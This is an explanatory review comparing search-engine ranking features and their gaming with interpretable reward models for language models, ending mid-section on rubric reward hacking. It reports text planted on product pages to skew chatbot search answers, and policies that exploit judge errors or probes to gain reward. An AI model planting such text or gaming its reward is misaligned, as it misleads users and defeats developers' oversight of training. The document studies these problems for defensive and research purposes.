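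Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to comparing formulas and learned rankers under equal effort, since the researchers tuned each program separately for each ranker. But the programs weren't equally powerful, because the word-matching program could replace only one sentence while a language model could rewrite the whole text. BM25 is also just one text-matching formula and lacks the links, clicks and quality features that a ranker like Google's uses. The student competitions with LambdaMART and BERT came closer to equal effort by people, but both rankers were learned. Neither study compared hand-set weights with trained weights on the same features.

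A ranker can discourage imitation by rewarding pages that differ from those already listed. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, analysed two common ways of doing this and found a conflict between varied results and a stable set of pages. One method rewards a page for covering meanings of the query that higher pages have missed. When the meanings are spread evenly around a central one, every writer's best choice is the same compromise between them, so the results are stable but identical. When the meanings are spread unevenly, there may be no stable outcome.

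The second method rewards a page for differing from the pages ranked above it. With two writers, the results are stable and varied, but with three there may again be no stable outcome.

Reinman and colleagues proposed scoring each page by exactly the benefit it adds for the user, and proved that this always allows at least one stable outcome. The proof assumes that writers know the ranker and gain whatever users gain. A spammer who earns money from misled visitors doesn't fit the second assumption, and the paper has no experiments with real writers.

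### Neural rankers and chatbot search

Small edits that a person would hardly notice can mislead a neural ranker. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) found that changing one to three words or word fragments could push a page down several places while leaving its meaning much the same. Their method searched for the changes that affected the score most, which needn't follow any pattern an engineer would think to check.

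Chatbot search adds another stage to attack. The system retrieves pages and puts them into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites a few of them. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, points out that the model reads these pages together, so text on one page can change how it treats the others, whereas ordinary keyword stuffing mainly changes a page's own score. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) showed that text planted on product pages could raise low-ranked products in a chatbot's answers, and the attack also worked on Perplexity, a commercial service.

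Site owners can also try to make a page more quotable without attacking the model. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. They measured how much of the answer came from the page and how prominently the page featured in it. The best methods, which included adding statistics, quotations and citations, raised this visibility by up to about 40 percent in relative terms, equivalent to going from 20 to 28 percent of an answer. Keyword stuffing gave little or no benefit.

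Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *C-SEO Bench*, which covered question answering and product recommendations. Most of the rewriting methods had little effect, and some lowered the page's rank in the answer. Moving a page higher in the list the model read, which is much the same aim as ordinary SEO, worked better. The gains also shrank as more sites adopted the same method. The two studies measured success differently, so the second wasn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the 40 percent figure is a poor guide to what a site owner can expect.

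Making attacks less likely to succeed may not stop them either. Hu models two competing sellers who each choose whether to attack the chatbot, and finds that a lower success rate can encourage attacks. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two sellers share a market equally, a lone successful attack captures all of it, and two successful attacks at once drive away half the buyers.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Average gain from attacking first | Average loss per period once both attack |
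|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% of the market | 16% of the market |
| 40% | 20% of the market | 4% of the market |

Halving the success rate halves the gain but cuts the later loss to a quarter, because the loss requires both attacks to succeed. A seller who would have held back to avoid starting a long fight therefore has less reason to do so. Hu's model also includes the cost of an attack, which can reverse this effect, and it assumes that sellers can see what their competitors do. It does not estimate how common the problem is in practice.

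### Predictable and unpredictable failures

People can often predict how a hand-made feature will fail from its definition. BM25 counts matching words, so keyword stuffing raises its score, up to a known ceiling. A misspelt query word matches nothing, so typos should hurt BM25 too. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing one character in each query. In a separate test, they trained rankers on one collection of pages and used them on another. The table shows how much of its usual score each ranker lost.

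| Ranker | One-character typo | Trained on a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23% | 2% |
| LambdaMART | 13% | 19% |
| BERT | 28% | 61% |
| ColBERT | 26% | 67% |

BM25's score barely fell when the collection changed, because it has only a few constants to tune. LambdaMART, which learns how to combine hand-made features, handled typos best. ColBERT, a neural ranker built on BERT, was the most accurate of the four when queries were spelt correctly and it was trained on the collection it searched, but it lost two-thirds of its score when it was trained on a different one. A spelling corrector is an obvious fix for typos. To fix ColBERT's loss, engineers would have to find out what differs between the two collections, then retrain and retest it.

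## Does keeping the features secret help?

If engineers can predict how a feature will fail, so can a site owner who knows the feature and the curve applied to it. Search companies have therefore kept most of their formulas secret, but two large leaks have exposed parts of them, and a US court has ordered Google to share some of its data. Nobody has measured well how the leaks affected spam. In theory, secrecy protects a ranker that doesn't account for gaming, but it can reduce the accuracy of one that does.

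### The Yandex and Google leaks

In January 2023, source code from Yandex, Russia's most popular search engine, appeared online. TechRadar's *Yandex caught scraping Google SEO code* (2023) cites a report that a former employee leaked 44.7 gigabytes of files, containing all the company's source code except its anti-spam rules. Another former employee had tried to sell the search engine's code for about $30,000 in 2015, according to Taylor's *Yandex Data Leak* (2023).

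Yandex's leaked source code contained 17,854 ranking factors, its term for features, according to Search Engine Land's *Yandex scrapes Google and other SEO learnings from the source code leak*. Most of the discussion was about one file that listed 1,922 of them. Russian Search News (2023) found that Yandex had marked 244 of these as unused and 988 as deprecated, which left about 690, many with little description. Yandex also used boosted trees to combine its features, so a site owner who understood a feature still couldn't look up a single weight for it.

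The Google leak revealed the names and descriptions of more than 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could record about pages, links and sites, but no ranking code. The SEO specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of the internal documentation in May 2024, after it had been publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by accident. Some names referred to a site's authority, to good and bad clicks, and to data from the Chrome browser, all of which Google's representatives had played down or denied using in ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned that they were incomplete and partly out of date. They didn't show which attributes affected ranking or by how much.

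No published study appears to have measured whether manipulation rose after either leak. Bevendorff and colleagues took measurements for a year, but they didn't cover Yandex and stopped before the Google leak. A simple before-and-after comparison for Google would be hard to interpret, because the company had changed its ranking systems and spam policies in March 2024. The leaks may have helped spammers without anyone noticing, or the missing details may have made them less useful than they looked.

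### Names without curves

Hyung-Jin Kim, the Google engineer, takes the second view of the Google leak. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a call with him, the leaked documents name components of the ranking system but don't give the curves and thresholds, and "alone do not give you enough details".

Suppose the leak reveals that Google counts linking sites, and Google scores the count with the sigmoid from the earlier example. The owner of a page with 20 linking sites is considering buying links from 60 more. If the curve's midpoint is 50, the purchase raises the feature's value from 0.05 to 0.95. If the midpoint is 100, it raises the value from almost nothing to 0.12. Without knowing the midpoint, the owner can't tell whether the links are worth the money.

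Kim thought that data on queries and clicks would probably fill this gap. A rival who could see which pages Google showed for millions of queries, and how users responded, could look for the number of links at which pages start to rank higher. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of that call, Pandu Nayak said that just hundreds of pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate some features, and that a rival could come close to Google's ranking without obtaining the features at all.

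Anyone can type hundreds of queries into Google and record the results. If Nayak is right, secrecy was already doing little to protect those features from a competent outsider. But Google had an interest in making its features sound easy to copy. An approximation that orders existing pages well may also be a poor guide for a spammer, who needs to know how Google would rank a page with an unusual combination of features.

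### What the court ordered Google to share

The plaintiffs in the antitrust case wanted Google to give competitors its quality and popularity measures for each page in its index. In September 2025, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order this. He wanted to take away what Google had gained from its illegal contracts, which was mainly user data. He found that the quality measures came largely from other sources, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much the popularity measure depended on user data.

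Approved competitors will instead get a one-time snapshot of more basic information about each page: its address, any duplicates, when Google first saw and last crawled it, a flag for the type of device, and a spam score. Google must also share, at least twice, the user data behind RankEmbed and Glue, but it doesn't have to share the models it builds from these data. Glue is a log of queries and clicks that includes Navboost, whose 13 months of data are equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's.

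Google argued that a competitor could train a language model on these data to mimic its rankings. Mehta called this concern overstated. Google's expert, James Allan, had said only that competitors could improve their systems, not that they could match Google's quality. Google will also remove records to protect users' privacy, which will make the data less useful. When it shared search data under the EU's Digital Markets Act, its privacy filters excluded 99 percent of queries.

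Mehta expected the spam scores to help competitors avoid crawling worthless pages. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, replied in an affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). Spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites and replace the content with spam. With a leaked list of scores, they would know which sites Google considers low-risk, even without knowing how it calculated the scores.

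Reid's scenario is plausible, but it depends on a competitor losing the data, and the list would become less useful as sites changed and Google rescored them. Google had also shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement. Mehta's decision has a weak point too. He acknowledged that the record didn't establish how much the spam score relies on user data, but he withheld the popularity measure because of the same gap.

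In its final judgment of December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia tried to keep the data within a small group. It barred recipients from selling or sharing the data without permission and required them to requalify every year. Judge Mehta preferred these restrictions to relying on audits, because an audit may find a problem only after it has caused harm.

In May 2026 Mehta declined to pause the order while Google appealed, because sharing was still months away. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him as writing that the licence terms, safeguards and recipients were "far from established". MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause. Both sides have appealed,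 and they asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. So the order hasn't yet produced any evidence about Reid's prediction.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied what happens when the people being scored know the formula. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two moves. An institution announces a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. Each person then decides whether to pay to change those features. If $x$ stands for a person's original features and $x'$ for the altered ones, the person picks the $x'$ that maximizes

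$$v\,f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, $v$ is the value of being accepted, and $c$ is the cost of the change. The institution wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

Suppose an applicant scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6. Each 0.1 added to the score lowers the applicant's utility by 1, and passing raises it by 3. Reaching the threshold gives a net gain of 1, so gaming the score is worthwhile. The table shows two ways to change that choice.

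| Threshold | Cost of each 0.1 | Cost of passing | Net gain | Does the applicant game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | −1 | No |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | −1 | No |

A threshold of 0.8 still lets in an applicant who starts at 0.55. If only people who honestly score at least 0.6 deserve to pass, the institution should set the threshold at 0.9. Reaching it from 0.6 costs 3, which is just worth it (assuming people go ahead when they break even), while reaching it from 0.59 costs 3.1, which is not. The rule then accepts exactly the right people, even though everyone knows it. Hardt and colleagues show how to find nearly optimal rules of this kind for a broad class of costs. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam data from a Brazilian social network when they simulated gaming.

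The drawback is that deserving applicants have to game the feature too. An applicant who starts at 0.6 spends the whole value of passing, and one who starts at 0.8 spends 1. A feature that costs more to fake reduces this waste. If faking each 0.1 costs 2, a threshold of 0.75 separates the same two groups, and anyone who starts above 0.75 spends nothing. In search, links from trusted sites cost more to fake than repeated words. But a spammer who earns more from a high ranking than an honest site owner does can outspend that owner under any threshold. The example leaves this out because it gives everyone the same $v$.

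### When secrecy makes the rule less accurate

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the institution keeps such a rule secret. People then have to guess the rule from examples, such as friends who were accepted or rejected. The researchers call the resulting increase in the institution's errors the "price of opacity", and give conditions under which it is positive, so the institution would do better to publish the rule.

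In the example, suppose the institution keeps the threshold of 0.9 secret. A deserving applicant at 0.7 guesses that it is 0.8, spends 1 to get there, and is turned down. Another, at 0.65, guesses 1.0 and gives up because reaching it would cost 3.5. Even if the threshold were public, reaching 0.9 would cost every undeserving applicant more than it was worth, so secrecy can only add errors here.

The result changes if the institution ignores gaming and sets the threshold at 0.6. An applicant at 0.4 who knows the threshold will get in, but one who guesses 0.8 won't try, so secrecy keeps out someone who doesn't deserve to pass. How much secrecy helps a search engine therefore depends on how well the ranker works against people who understand it. Publishing the formula does little harm to a feature whose effect on the score is capped at a low level, such as BM25's word count, but a spam filter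 that looks for one pattern may become nearly useless once that pattern is public.

Secrecy also favours people who can afford to investigate. An SEO agency with hundreds of client sites can test where a threshold lies, while the owner of one small site has to guess or pay an agency. Google reduces this disadvantage by publishing some of what it rewards, such as pages that work well on phones, though it keeps its spam features secret.

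### Adding randomness

A public rule can also discourage gaming by being partly random. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) judge a rule by both the accuracy of its decisions and what deserving people spend on changing their features. They prove that a rule with a sharp threshold generally can't be the best by this combined measure, and that the best rule often gives nobody a reason to change their features.

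To see how, replace the threshold in the example with a chance of acceptance that rises by 30 percentage points for every 0.1.

| Score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

Raising a score by 0.1 still costs 1, but adds at most 30 percent of 3, or 0.9, to the expected value, so gaming is never worthwhile, even for people who know the whole table. The drawback is that an applicant at 0.7 fails one time in five, and an applicant at 0.5 passes one time in five.

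Braverman and Garg also point out that the institution has a reason to abandon such a rule. When nobody games the features, every score is accurate, so a sharp threshold at 0.6 would make no mistakes. But people would start gaming again as soon as they learned of the change. Braverman and Garg suggest that noisier features can sometimes have a similar effect without requiring the institution to commit to the rule.

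Their model gives each person one attempt, but a web spammer can make many. If each page with a score of 0.5 has an independent 20 percent chance of ranking well, a spammer who publishes five of them has a 67 percent chance of at least one success. Making one random draw for the whole site would remove this advantage until the spammer bought another domain. Similar randomization appears in training, where a developer might leave randomly chosen criteria out of a rubric.

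### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes that raise a page's score also help its visitors, although we have so far treated all such changes as waste. Repeating a keyword helps nobody, but making a page load faster helps visitors, so a search engine should want owners to know that speed raises the score.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) studies features that people can raise through either real improvement or gaming. A teacher sees a student's exam and homework marks, but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of copying adds 3 points to homework only. If both marks have a weight of 1, studying earns 4 and copying earns 3, so the student studies. If the teacher triples the weight on homework, studying earns 8 and copying earns 9, so the student copies, despite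 having no new way to cheat.

Changing the weights doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose an hour of copying adds 5 points to the homework mark and an hour spent smuggling in notes adds 5 points to the exam mark. Whatever the weights, an hour of study earns at most four times the larger weight, while an hour of cheating on the more heavily weighted mark earns five times that weight. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can make honest effort the best choice, a weighted sum can too. A more complicated formula therefore wouldn't help this teacher, who needs to make cheating harder or measure something else.

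In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call a change to a feature an improvement if it causes the quality the institution cares about to rise, and gaming if it leaves that quality unchanged. They prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, so data showing which features correlate with quality aren't generally enough.

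Panda, Google's 2011 classifier for low-quality sites, learned which properties were associated with sites that people trusted. Named authors may well have been associated with trust because careful publishers tended to name them, but adding a name to a careless article doesn't make it more accurate. To find out whether a feature itself makes pages more useful, a search company could change only that feature on a random half of a set of pages and ask raters who don't know which pages changed how useful each page is.

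## How are reward models built from features that people can read and edit?

Researchers have built readable rewards in four main ways, which differ in what people can change later.

| Features | Who sets the weights? | How do they combine? | What does an edit consist of? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for named attributes, such as helpfulness | Training on preferences | Weighted sum | Changing a weight, or adding or dropping an attribute |
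| Written rules or criteria that a judge marks | People, or a quick fit to ranked examples | Usually a weighted sum | Rewriting a criterion or changing its weight |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Training on preferences | Weighted sum | Changing a feature's weight |
| Probes for chosen properties | Nobody, because the scores are multiplied | Product | Retraining a probe or adding another factor |

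### Scores for named attributes

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness. They asked a language model to score each response on each feature, and rescaled the scores so that the average response gets 0. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted which of two responses people preferred. The method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as an ordinary reward model, but training sets only 14 weights, one for each feature and one for the response's length.

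With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the three largest weights were on helpfulness, detail and factuality. The table shows these weights applied to two of the paper's example answers to a question about what people can create with Java. One is a full sentence about Java applications and the other is just "Robots".

| Feature | Weight | Score of the sentence | Score of "Robots" | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
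| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |

Factuality has the smallest weight of the three but accounts for half of their combined gap, because the answers differ most on it. A developer who wants to know why one answer won therefore needs both the scores and the weights.

Feature names can also be misleading. When a smaller model, Flan-T5, did the scoring, the feature with the largest weight was "fail-to-consider-context". Its weight was positive, even though the name describes a flaw. In the paper's GPT-3.5 examples, good answers score higher on this feature than bad ones, so a high score apparently means that the answer did consider the context. A developer who trusted the name and made the weight negative would probably make the reward worse.

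*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a program that finds the features automatically. Its list did about as well as the hand-written one with the same number of features, and better with more.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt. It uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then uses the prompt to set the attributes' weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. Safety can get most of the weight for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer, and very little for an algebra question. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6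 for the ordinary reward model it was built from.

Most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with verbosity, and no set of non-negative weights could cancel that out. So the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long answer rated 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity gets $4 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$, while a short one rated 3.5 and 2 gets $3.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$, so the short answer moves ahead.

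Anyone can change $\lambda$ and calculate the effect. But the same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, so it also penalizes long answers to questions that need them. The gating network, which has three hidden layers, is harder to edit. A developer can read the 19 weights it produces for any one prompt, but changing them for a whole class of prompts means retraining the network or adding a rule that overrides it.

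### Written rules and rubrics

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) splits a written safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The features are these probabilities and a few more that summarize how good the response is overall. The reward is the weighted sum of the features plus the score of an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness.

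People decide which combinations of statements make a response better or worse, and a short training run finds weights that produce this ranking. For a response $a$ that should beat a response $b$, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a)$$

where $R$ is the total reward. If $a$ scores 2.4 and $b$ scores 2.0, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once $a$ leads by a full point. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with forbidden content. Policies trained on these weights generally refused more harmless requests.

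Developers edit the reward by rewriting a statement or the instructions that tell the judge how to check it. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand, compared the judge's answers with their own, and revised the instructions where the judge was wrong. A correction then applies to every response the judge reads. Preferences collected from people are slower to correct because fixing a problem often requires new labels. For example, some annotators had favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. But rules need a capable judge. The smallest model was right 44 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, while the largest was right about 94 percent of the time.

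A rubric can have different criteria for every prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to the right diagnosis, 3 to a warning about a drug interaction and 2 to plain language. A response that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

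If the developer raises the weight of the warning from 3 to 10, the same response scores 7/17 = 0.41. Because the formula divides by the total weight, the diagnosis now accounts for 29 percent of the reward instead of 50 percent, even though its own weight has not changed.

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt with the help of a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. Their medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts, so it has roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria. Changing the weight for "optional" affects every rubric that has an optional criterion. Rewording one criterion affects a single prompt, whereas a Google engineer who redraws the curve for a feature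 can affect every query that uses it.

Some criteria don't need a language model as judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rubrics in which code checks anything with a definite answer, such as a time or a multiple-choice letter, and a language model judges the rest. A developer can predict the effect of editing a code-checked criterion because the code applies it the same way every time.

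Rubrics also differ in how they treat pitfalls, which are errors a response should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which avoiding a pitfall earns points like any other criterion. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a pitfall is a veto that cancels the credit from the other criteria. The table adds a pitfall, recommending an unproven drug, to the medical rubric and keeps the rubric's original weights. The pitfall has a weight of 2 in the middle column.

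| Response | Reward if avoiding the pitfall earns points | Reward if the pitfall is a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, plain language, no unproven drug | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Right diagnosis, plain language, unproven drug | 0.58 | 0 |
| Blank | 0.17 | 0 |

The points system gives a blank response some reward for avoiding mistakes, while the veto can eliminate a good response's reward because of a single wrong decision by the judge. A developer who adds a pitfall therefore needs to know which formula the rubric uses.

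Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Policies trained this way did better overall than those trained on the weighted sum, whose fixed weights "can be brittle". But the judge combines the criteria itself, so a developer can't calculate the effect of a new weight.

Even with a weighted sum, each criterion is an instruction to a language model, and its wording and format can affect the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that a criterion's meaning can drift while its text stays the same, for instance because the developer has retrained the judge. To detect this, they propose having the judge rescore a fixed set of responses and correlating the new scores with the old ones, but they haven't yet tested the method. The problem matters outside research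 because technical reports for models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 describe training with rubrics or similar criteria.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Zhang and colleagues train their sparse autoencoder reward model, SARM, in two stages. First, a Llama model processes about a billion tokens of web text, and the autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity of one of the Llama model's middle layers from a small number of active features. They train it only on the activity at the last token of each sentence, which encourages features that describe the whole sentence instead of single words. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

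In the second stage, the researchers discard the layers above the autoencoder and train a weight for each feature on 80,000 preference comparisons. The reward is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active at the end of the response. This stage freezes the autoencoder but keeps training the layers below it, so the activity that reaches the autoencoder changes and a feature's meaning may shift. GPT-4o therefore describes the features only after training has finished.

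SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3 as a judge, an ordinary reward model based on the same size of Llama scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size and trained that instead, the score fell to 68.4. Using readable features didn't reduce accuracy here, although versions of SARM based on a smaller Llama scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

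The researchers tested editing by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe responses in a separate dataset. Scores rose for good responses to safety questions, but the distribution of scores stayed largely the same for all other responses, including bad answers to the same questions.

Part of this result follows from the formula, because when a feature is inactive, $z_i$ is 0 and changing $w_i$ cannot affect the score. The test therefore mainly shows that this feature was active on the right responses. The test covers only one feature, and comparing distributions could miss large changes to a few responses.

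Other features have less accurate names. GPT-4o labeled feature 60427 as communication, privacy and ethical considerations. The feature activates on a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also on a stock closing line that invites further questions. A developer who raised this feature's weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward responses for ending politely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the features will match the concepts people want.

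### Probes as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, probes help to reduce false statements by Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. To train the probes, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, to label claims and corrections. The probes imitate these labels at about a ninetieth of the cost. Training the policy then works as follows:

1. The policy answers a question, and one probe finds the factual claims in the answer.
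2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. For each suspicious claim, the policy decides whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
4. A third probe scores withdrawals and a fourth scores corrections. Both read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the passage.
5. The frozen copy also acts as a judge and scores whether the passage is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of these two scores and the probe's score.
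6. Reinforcement learning makes passages with high rewards more likely.

The frozen copy matters because reinforcement learning changes the policy's internal activity. If the probes read the policy itself, the policy could learn to change the activity they measure without writing better corrections.

If a correction gets 0.5 from the probe, 0.9 for legibility and 0.8 for being on topic, its reward is the product, 0.36. A zero on any of the three would make the reward zero. Doubling every probe score would double every correction's reward and leave their order unchanged, so the probe has no weight to edit in the usual sense. A developer could get the effect of a weight by raising the probe's score to a power. The logarithm of the reward would then be a weighted sum of logarithms, the form that the Google engineer Pandu Nayak described for search.

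To change what a probe detects, the developer has to collect new labels and retrain it. The probe is named after the labels it learned from, but nobody specified which patterns of activity it uses to predict them.

### Does an edit do what its label says?

In 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann looked for features that affected the score of an ordinary reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features in each. They used a quick approximation to pick out the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then switched these off one at a time to measure their actual effect on the score.

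Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, although the phrase gave the user no new information. The researchers found four features that responded to the phrase, including one for thanks and one for the punctuation after it. Switching off all four lowered the score, but in most versions it stayed higher than the plain answer's. Similarly, switching off three features removed only part of the bonus for responses that told users they were right and apologized.

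The experiment used only a few short prompts, and a longer search might have found more of the missing features. But switching off the features with the right names might not be enough, for several reasons.

A sparse autoencoder often splits an idea among several features. Suppose a phrase raises a reward model's score by 3 points. A feature for "no problem" adds 1.2 of them, one for thanks adds 0.8, and one for punctuation adds 0.4. Dozens of weaker features add another 0.3, and the last 0.3 comes from activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If a developer switches off the three obvious features, the phrase loses 2.4 points, but a policy can still gain the other 0.6 by adding it.

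Features can also overlap, and their names are only approximate. Riggs and Brinkmann found two features that both responded to repeated text, one of them mainly to the punctuation after it.

In the earlier search example, by contrast, the engineers who raised the midpoint of the curve for linking sites knew exactly what the feature counted, so they didn't have to guess which pages would drop.

Search features can overlap too. Link counts and PageRank do, for example, but engineers can see from their definitions that they use the same links. A developer working with a sparse autoencoder may not discover that features overlap until an edit has less effect than expected.

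### How far edits spread

Changing one of SARM's weights can't alter any other feature, because the weights are applied at the end of the calculation. Switching off a feature in the middle of a network is riskier, because later layers use the altered activity in their own calculations.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured the side effects of steering 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four language models, and concluded that steering a feature is "rarely clean". The same change could push a model's output in different directions in different texts and disturb unrelated features in later layers.

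A feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and these directions aren't fully independent. Riggs and Brinkmann's two features for repeated text had a cosine similarity of 0.14, so adding 10 units along one direction also moves the activity 1.4 units along the other. That shift is small, but an edit can affect many features at once.

Duan could partly predict which features would cause the most trouble before changing any of them, for example by counting similar directions nearby. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1, they disturbed fewer others, but their effects weren't reliably more consistent. The best predictor of trouble also differed from model to model. Duan studied models that write text, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

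*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on reward models directly. Many reward models give higher scores to responses with headings, bold text and bullet points, even when a plain response is more accurate. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Most of these features were in the first few layers, which mainly process the surface form of the text.

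The researchers switched off 10 of these features in each of six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest comparisons in a benchmark that tests for style bias, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. When they instead suppressed the difference in activity between formatted and plain responses without first separating it into features, performance dropped severely. The features therefore made a fairly precise edit possible for a property as visible as formatting.

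To switch off a feature, Sun and colleagues replace the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which is never exact. In the layers they used, reconstruction alone changed a response's score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. The errors were much larger in later layers, so the method may not work as well for properties that a model represents there. To see what an edit did, a developer should compare the edited scores with scores from an unedited reconstruction, as well as with the original ones.

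The effects of editing a rule are easier to contain. If the judge checks each statement separately, rewriting one does not change its answers to the others, although refitting the weights can still shift the balance between them. Before training a policy, Mu and colleagues score responses held out of the fitting and count how often a flawed response scores higher than the ideal one. Like Google's replay of saved ratings in 1998, this test catches mistakes only on examples that someone thought to include.

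## What happens when a policy is trained against such a reward?

A test on a fixed set of responses, like the one Mu and colleagues used, shows how a reward scores those responses, but a policy writes new ones during training. When researchers trained policies against rubrics, the policies earned credit for things their answers didn't contain, and their answers grew longer and less accurate. Training on rewards computed from a model's internal activity reduced false statements in one experiment and cut accuracy by almost half in another.

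### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

The most detailed experiment is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They separated two ways a rubric score can rise without the answers getting better. The judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or it may grade every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters.

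To measure the judge's errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. During training, one model judged the answers using a rubric written for each prompt. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked answers from different stages of training against the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores came from the judging.

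Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked how many of these the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

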